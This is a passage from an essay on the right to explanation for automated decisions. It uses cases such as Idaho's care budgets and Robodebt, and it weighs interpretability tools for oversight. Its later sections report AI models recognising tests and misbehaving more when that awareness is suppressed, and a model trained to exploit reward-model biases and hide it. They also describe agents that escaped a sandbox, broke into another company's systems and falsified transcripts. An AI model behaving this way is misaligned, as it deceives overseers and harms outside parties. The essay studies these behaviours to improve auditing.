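She would have grounds for appeal if a change reversed the outcome or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was near the cut-off. She would also have grounds if three or more changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but the rejection would stand until someone had judged the reasons.

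The main advantage over a counterfactual explanation is that Maria chooses which facts to change. If the employer wrote the explanation, it could choose to tell her only about the technologies. In New York, Glenn Rodríguez could have used this right to find out how one disputed answer affected his COMPAS score.

The tests need care, however. Maria's application lists 25 years of experience, so changing her graduation year to 2011 describes someone who could hardly exist, and the result may reveal little about how the model treats younger engineers. She would have to change the dates of her jobs as well. Random variation is also a problem. Stewart suggests, from informal testing, that rewording an application without changing its meaning can shift a ranking by 2 to 5 points. If each harmless change had a 5 percent chance of passing the threshold, someone who tried 50 of them would have a 92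 percent chance of finding at least one that did. Repeating each test several times would help separate real effects from luck.

An organization could also cheat by treating test applications differently from real ones, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests.

Many people couldn't design useful tests, so Stewart proposes standard sets that run on request, with publicly funded experts for harder cases. A good precedent is fair-housing testing in the United States, in which trained testers from civil rights groups pose as applicants who differ only in a trait such as race.

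Even well-designed tests find only errors that show up when someone changes an input. They wouldn't have revealed the bad records behind Idaho's formula or the lack of validation in Jeffrey Ewert's case. An Australian who tested Robodebt would still have needed a court to stop it.

### How the law chooses

Whether GDPR Article 22 covers a decision depends mainly on whether a person took part in it, which is a poor guide to who needs an explanation. A patient whose nursing care ends has more at stake than a customer refused a €10 phone contract, but a doctor's signature may put the patient's case outside the article.

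The EU is considering changes to this rule in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace disputes. At present, if a human could make a decision just as effectively, that can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary. Under the proposal, this would no longer be enough by itself to defeat that claim, so Uber could more easily have defended its automated fraud checks.

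Companies could also refuse requests for personal data on broader grounds, for example by arguing that a worker wanted the data as evidence for an employment dispute. This seems the more serious change, because workers without the data may be unable to show that a decision was wrong. The institute represents the unions' side, and the proposal was still before the European Parliament in mid-November 2026.

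Under the EU AI Act, whether a decision requires an explanation depends mostly on what the AI system is used for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organization that used such a system for "clear and meaningful explanations" (quoted in Sovrano et al.) of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human was involved in making the decision.

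This list is better, but its coverage depends on what counts as AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A scheme like Robodebt and the decision trees in Michigan's MiDAS would probably be excluded, although these systems were among those that made the most errors. Idaho's formula is harder to classify, because statistical software derived its weights from past records.

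It is also unclear when Article 86 takes effect. In 2026 the EU adopted the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October, says the rules for Annex III systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and the timeline gives no separate date for Article 86, which is not in the chapter on high-risk systems. Someone refused a loan today could argue that the right already exists, and the lender could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the rules defining the category apply.

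One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they merely bought time. A lender doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant what part a score played in her refusal, even if it makes sense to wait for standards on testing or documentation.

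### Should some decisions exclude AI?

Rane (2025), in *Position*, takes the stricter view that AI in its current form should not make any decision that requires due process under the US Constitution. Rane argues that even the creators of a large neural network can't say why it reached a particular result, so more openness from its owner would not solve the problem.

Rane distinguishes between types of model. Someone using a logistic regression could rank its factors and describe them in plain English. Someone using a random forest, which combines many decision trees, could limit the trees' depth or show one tree. But Rane expects most AI researchers would reject outright using a language model to end someone's disability benefits.

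The main example, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, supports the argument only weakly. Idaho's formula ran in a spreadsheet, and the judge ordered clearer notices and regular testing but did not order the state to stop using formulas. *Goldberg* also requires reasons for a decision, not a full account of its causes.

Rane's position is most convincing when nobody can defend the result without pointing to the model. An official who cuts a woman's benefits because a therapist's report describes her walking unaided has given her a reason she can dispute. A neural network's score of 0.44 is not such a reason, however many explanation methods the agency runs on it. Nor is a score that nobody can verify a disputable reason for dismissing a teacher, as happened in Houston.

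### Choosing by what an explanation could fix

Another way to choose is to estimate how many mistakes an explanation would correct and how much harm each one does. This turns the second factor in *Mathews*, the value of an additional safeguard, into rough arithmetic:

value of explaining = people affected × error rate × extra share of errors corrected × loss per error

The extra share is the proportion of errors that people would get corrected with the explanation but not without it. No one measured this share in these disputes, so the formula is more useful for working out what to ask than for calculating an exact answer.

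The loss from a wrong decision depends on timing as well as money. A patient needs the reasons before she has to leave a nursing facility, because winning an appeal months later can't replace the care she missed. A borrower with a wrong entry in her file can often correct it and apply again.

A high error rate doesn't always call for more explanation. An agency with a system as unreliable as Michigan's MiDAS should switch it off and review every case, not write better letters. Explanations are more useful when the errors have many causes, such as a misfiled note in one case and an outdated address in another. An audit may miss these errors, while the person affected could spot the one in her case at once. Karlan and Kugelberg object to a right to explanation partly because the cases that need one are scattered, but affected people are often best placed to find scattered errors.

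The person must also be able to check the explanation. She knows whether her brother can do his own laundry or whether she missed a loan payment, but not whether a database of six million patients predicts her recovery well. Telling her about the database therefore gives her little to dispute.

If a plain rule produced the decision, the organization can state it in a sentence, as Australia could have stated its averaging rule. If there is no such rule, the organization should first consider whether something simpler than an explanation would reveal the error. Reading the file may be enough. Rerunning the system with one answer changed can show how that answer affected the decision, and checking a random sample of past decisions can show how often the system is wrong.

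### What explaining would have cost Idaho

Idaho's care budgets are one of the few cases with figures for comparing the cost of explanations with the money they could restore. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012), the state estimated that explaining budget changes would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year. The plaintiff K.S. had lost $8,668.41. Correcting 16 wrong cuts of that size would restore about $138,700 a year to participants, slightly more than the analysts would cost.

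The staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of the roughly 3,600 participants, or 360 to 540 people. Explanations would have restored as much money as they cost if they had helped just 3 to 4 percent of these people.

The state's estimate may also have been too high. A former assessor, Laurel Larsen, said listing and explaining the changes in a person's needs would take 30 minutes or less. Even if every participant's needs had changed, that would come to 1,800 hours a year, about one full-time job. Officials would have had to describe changes to the formula separately, but could have reused much of that text. Judge Winmill thought the state had overstated the expense because it assumed the letters had to provide a complete defense for a lawsuit.

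There are several reasons not to take the figure of 16 too literally:

- K.S. was one plaintiff, and nobody established that her cut was typical or even mistaken.
- A budget can be too low without having changed, and a letter about changes wouldn't help with that.
- The state feared that its database would need an upgrade costing "millions of dollars." At $2 million, an invented figure, it would take 231 corrected cuts to match the upgrade.
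- Every restored budget costs the state as much as the participant gains.

The last point matters most to a state looking for savings. Sixteen corrections would have cost Idaho about $270,000 in the first year, including care and analysts. The comparison makes sense only if withholding care from someone entitled to it counts as a loss rather than a saving. *Mathews* treats it as a loss, since the benefit of a safeguard is the wrongful losses it prevents.

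Explanations might also have saved some money. Between 352 and 529 participants appealed their budgets, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014). The same court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) includes a service coordinator's estimate that a hearing usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of preparation. A family that knew a cut came from a new formula might not have spent that time gathering medical records to prove that nothing had changed.

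### What was missing in each dispute

The disputes differ in what people lacked and in how easily someone could have supplied it:

| Disputed decision | Main missing item | What could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Notice | A letter stating the accusation and warning that silence would count as fraud |
| Robodebt | Notice | A sentence about averaging, though people also needed a court that could stop it |
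| Job applications ranked by software | Notice | A statement that software ranked the applicant, and whose |
| Idaho's care budgets | Reasons for a change | Last year's answers run through this year's formula |
| A loan refused over a namesake's debt | Input data | The credit file |
| Walls's stricter supervision in Kansas | Input data | The completed questionnaire and points |
| Ewert's prison assessments in Canada | Validation data | A study comparing Indigenous prisoners' scores with later offenses |
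| Amsterdam's welfare investigations | Validation data | Counts of needless investigations for each group |
| UnitedHealth's nursing-care denials | The model's role | Referral rules, review dates and logs |
| The canceled humanities grants | The model's role | The stored prompts and answers |
| New York parole refusals using COMPAS | Internal cause | The weight given to age, or a rerun with one answer changed |
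| Language models that treat identical résumés differently | Internal cause | Matched résumés to find the bias, and access to the model's internals to trace it |

Some of these people needed more than one item, and several also needed a decision-maker with the power to correct the result. Still, an internal cause is the main missing item in only two rows, COMPAS and the language models. The company behind COMPAS could have supplied the cause by disclosing the weights, so only the language-model row required research into a network's internal calculations.

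The table probably understates how often internal causes matter, because an error with no outward sign is unlikely to lead to a dispute.

### Decisions that need little explanation

When a new law changes everyone's benefits in the same way, a short general notice may be enough. In 1983 a federal appeals court accepted a nearly boilerplate letter telling Massachusetts welfare recipients that federal law had changed and citing the new rules. Winmill discussed that case in 2014 and thought he might accept such a letter for an across-the-board change. He wouldn't accept one for Idaho's budgets, because they also depended on each person's needs.

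A decision that applies a simple rule to a fact the person already knows needs little explanation beyond naming that fact. An applicant who lacks a required nursing license can understand a rejection that names the license. The employer should name it because its records may be wrong, but nobody has to analyze the software.

Stewart would require only group statistics for low-stakes decisions that people can easily reverse or ignore, such as which film to recommend. That seems sufficient unless the recommendations affect something more important, such as who sees a job advertisement.

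An agency that uses a model only to choose whom to investigate, as with SyRI, could let an auditor check the model instead of explaining it to suspects. An audit is not enough when the model's flag itself costs someone money. A driver whose account Uber suspends over suspected fraud needs to know the accusation immediately.

### The objection from dignity

A company's decision to refuse someone a €10 phone contract would come near the bottom of any ranking by consequences. The customer might still object to being turned away without an explanation. The duties of consideration that Grant, Behrends and Basl defend would support her objection. On that view, ranking decisions by their consequences leaves out the wrong an institution does when it treats a person as just a data record.

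American law partly supports this view. When Idaho argued in 2014 that some participants had lost nothing, Winmill answered that denying someone due process is an injury whatever the result of a hearing. He relied on *Carey v. Piphus*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about students whose schools had suspended them without a proper hearing. But the Court also held that if the suspensions were justified and the students couldn't prove any other harm, they could recover no more than one dollar.

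Another flaw in ranking by money is that the same sum matters more to someone who has less. Losing $50 a month may be a nuisance to one person but force another to skip meals. Ranking by hardship instead would account for this, but the phone customer's case would still rank low.

The objection justifies a minimum whatever the stakes: a notice that a model was involved, a true reason, and a person who will answer questions. It doesn't justify giving everyone a full account of the model's calculations, since an institution can consider someone's case properly without providing one. A polished paragraph from a language model wouldn't meet the minimum if the reason it gave had nothing to do with the decision.

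Even at the state's own estimate, explaining the changes in Idaho would have cost about $37 per participant a year. Someone who cares only about consequences would ask how many wrong cuts that would prevent, but a person who cares about dignity might think it worth paying even if every cut were correct.

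## Which interpretability research would help oversight most?

In most of the disputes over benefits, credit and parole, someone could have exposed the fault by opening a file, rerunning the system or counting its mistakes. These checks are fairly cheap and work on any kind of model. Interpretability research costs far more, so the best reason to fund it is to find faults that these checks would miss.

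### What outside checks miss

A model can give acceptable reasons while something else drives its decision. Karvonen and Marks caught race and gender bias in résumé screening by swapping names, but they already suspected those two factors. If a model marks applicants down for something nobody has thought of, such as a phrase that one region's schools teach, an auditor has no obvious swap to try. A tool that lists what the model represents internally as it reads an application might help the auditor find one.

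A model can also behave differently during a test. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios meant to tempt it into misbehaving. It never misbehaved, but in over 80 percent of them it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers then weakened the internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some versions of the change it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases. Random changes of the same kind had neither effect. Anthropic thinks recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor, but the ordinary test had found no misbehavior.

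An agency can often avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of real decisions, as the inspector general did with Medicare denials. Such a review comes too late if a developer needs the answer before release or if a single bad action could do enormous damage.

Sampling also misses flaws that appear only on rare inputs. Suppose a model makes an error on one application in 100,000. An auditor who checks 1,000 random decisions has about a 1 percent chance of seeing an error, and would have to check about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

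### Finding features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes activations, the long lists of numbers that Karvonen and Marks edited to reduce hiring bias. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

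Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar, so a reviewer would soon have too many to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tried averaging the activations over a whole message first. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and a small model wrongly answered 95. The usual features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged method found one for wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a message 77 percent of the time. But it could use them to pick the right message out of ten only 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for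 the usual features. The usual features often capture particular words, which a patient disputing a therapist's note would need.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that researchers can often skip the extra network and read a model's own neurons. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

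Finding a concept inside a model doesn't prove that the concept affected the decision. A model that reads an application may well represent the applicant's sex if the text reveals it, even if that representation doesn't affect the result.

### Changing a feature to test its effect

Researchers can test whether a feature matters by strengthening or weakening it and seeing whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They then weakened one feature associated with refusing requests, and accuracy rose to 93 percent.

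Changing one feature recovered about 58 of the 67 lost answers. The researchers traced most of the problem to the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of a text affects later calculations. The refusal feature, combined with features that respond to harm, had reduced attention to the correct option. The researchers presented these findings as preliminary.

Deleting the harmful statement would have been enough to show that it changed the answers. The intervention also shows how the statement changed them, which a developer may need to know for a repair but a person contesting a decision usually doesn't. Interventions are more valuable when nobody can delete the suspected cause from the input, as with Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. They need controls like the random changes in that experiment, because a large enough disturbance to a model can change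 its answers even if it has nothing to do with the suspected cause.

### Translating internal activity into text

A newer method produces English sentences about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work together:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description.
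2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The reconstruction's score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The systems for Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

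Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translated Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text to look for test awareness that the model hadn't put in writing. Each transcript was checked at 50 random points and counted if any of the translations referred to a test. More than 5 percent of transcripts counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The share was 26 percent on a well-known set of coding problems, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. Checking more points would raise these percentages, so they are useful mainly for comparing tests.

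The translations also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples with questions translated into English and answers left in the original language.

However, many of the claims in these translations are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 translator's claims about a text's theme fit the text, compared with 28 percent of its claims about people or things in the text and 24 percent of its claims about details. In the same article's experiment on a small model, the translator first learned from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, 99.3 percent of its claims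 were still implausible, but its reconstruction score was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a translator with a normal start. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a translation is true. Larger models may do better, but these checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is right.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closest to testing what matters in a dispute. They showed a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A judge model then had to work out from the translation alone whether the mark had influenced the answer.

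They improved the translator in several ways, including by giving it activations from more of the model's layers, and it got better at most tasks but not at this one. They also cite research in which several methods of reading activations, including translation, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. The title of another paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is a fair description of this weakness.

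The length of the explanations is a further obstacle. The translator writes about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so a 55-page court file with 500 tokens a page would require almost 14 million tokens of explanation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that translating 5 percent of positions kept nearly all of the success rate on three of four datasets. That would cut the explanation to about 700,000 tokens if the result holds for court files, but their datasets concerned concealment and hidden instructions to a model.

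### Auditing a model for a planted objective

Researchers have to plant a hidden objective in a model before they can test whether auditors can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from fake documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

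An AI agent then investigated Haiku. It succeeded if it discovered that Haiku had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. With translations of Haiku's activations but no access to its training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without the translations, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is an improvement, but a failed search is still weak evidence that a model is safe. If auditors initially thought a model had a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective, one unsuccessful search at this success rate should lower their estimate only to about 9 percent. The auditors also knew from earlier research which layer to examine, which they wouldn't know for an unfamiliar model. The output of translators trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

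Records were again very useful. When the agent could search the collection that contained the fake documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the translations didn't help. It did worse with a larger collection that also included data from later training, because it mostly searched the later data.

### Where should the effort go?

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly toward a complete account of how a model produces its behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December why the team had shifted over the previous year toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the chain of thought may miss more. Investigators also need to know now why a model attacked a real computer system or covered up something it had done. Translating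 activations has proved more tractable than complete explanation, and tools that do this already support some of the company's monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress.

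The best argument for continuing to seek a complete explanation is that any partial search could have missed a hidden objective, so only a nearly complete account could give much assurance that there isn't one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry notes that Goodfire's figures come from preliminary audits and that its one example from a trillion-parameter model is hand-picked.

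Cynthia Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models is strong for credit scores and care budgets. But a points table can't process the text of a court file, so the simpler alternative for tasks that require reading one may be to leave them to people.

Supporters of behavioral testing can point out that a model harms people through what it does, whatever is going on inside it. Outsiders can run these tests without the model's weights, and the results are easier to explain to a judge. The main weakness is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than the company believes.

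These methods help only auditors who can use them. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry writes that they had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't question the main model involved. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

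Access to the model would have let the investigators test their theories, though it might not have settled what happened, because the tools for studying such long episodes are immature. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Providing such access seems the most worthwhile step, because it also makes behavioral tests and record checks more informative.

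### What a contested decision would require

A useful method should show whether a named factor influenced a particular output. Researchers can check this by changing the factor and running the model again, as Bazzani and Mossing did. A method that reads activations should outperform guesses based on the transcript alone before anyone relies on it in a dispute. Interventions are closer to meeting this standard than translations of activations are.

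Interpretability research should also explain changes between versions. K.S. needed to know why the same care needs had produced a smaller budget. With a language model, the developer could run the same cases through the old and new versions, then examine their internal workings to find out why the results differed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. An employer that promised to retrain its hiring model to ignore age could likewise have to show that the model had stopped using age, not just hidden its use. This comparison works only for an updated version of the same model, because a model trained from scratch has no matching neurons.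 *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead describes differences between activations in words.

Tools that explain decisions need a measured error rate that includes false alarms. Suppose a tool detects 80 percent of the decisions affected by a hidden factor and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If the factor affected 10 decisions in every 1,000, the tool would flag 8 of these and about 50 unaffected ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Researchers can measure both kinds of error by planting factors in some models but not others. The test cases should resemble the decisions in dispute.

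Finally, the explanation has to hold up when an opposing expert tests it. She should be able to repeat the analysis, try another layer and check the result by a different method. A protective order like the one for Rudin in the COMPAS case could give her the access she needs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions about activations, a format that seems suited to a hearing. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, rewording the question shifted the models' scores by about 10 percent. A question like "Did the assistant refuse on ethical grounds?" also suggests its own answer, like a leading question to a witness.

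### How far can lawsuits guide research on advanced models?

Somebody noticed the harm in each of these disputes, and most of the systems were simple. Michigan's decision trees couldn't recognize an audit and behave better during it. If an advanced model concealed a failure, there might be no plaintiff. Judging research by how often it would have helped litigants therefore undervalues tools for finding concealed failures, even if such failures are common. This approach also depends on someone being able to correct a mistake afterward, which may not be possible with a model that can break into computer systems.

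Several priorities still hold despite this objection. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed much the same things as the lawyers in Idaho: trustworthy records, the version of the system that had acted, and permission to test it. Error rates matter at least as much for concealed failures, because a false assurance could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Independent checks matter more, because a developer may not want to find a problem that would delay a release.

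Looking inside models matters more for oversight than the disputes suggest, and the research can't focus only on named factors. A rejected applicant can ask about her age, but overseers may need to find an objective that nobody has thought to ask about. Open-ended tools such as translation are better suited to that search, though they are worse at proving what influenced a decision.

The standard of proof should also depend on what the evidence is used for. A parole board shouldn't keep someone in prison because of a translation that gets most details wrong. A developer can reasonably use the same translation as a reason to search the training data, as Anthropic did with the answers in Russian, because a false lead would only waste some work.

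Concealed failures may be rare, however, and current tools may not find them. Much of the evidence for these tools comes from tests on models in which researchers planted an objective, and an objective that arose by accident might be harder to recognize. If a welfare agency can afford a reliable log or a tool for reading activations, but not both, it should still buy the log. The choice is harder for a company whose models work for days without supervision, because the models may write much of the log themselves.
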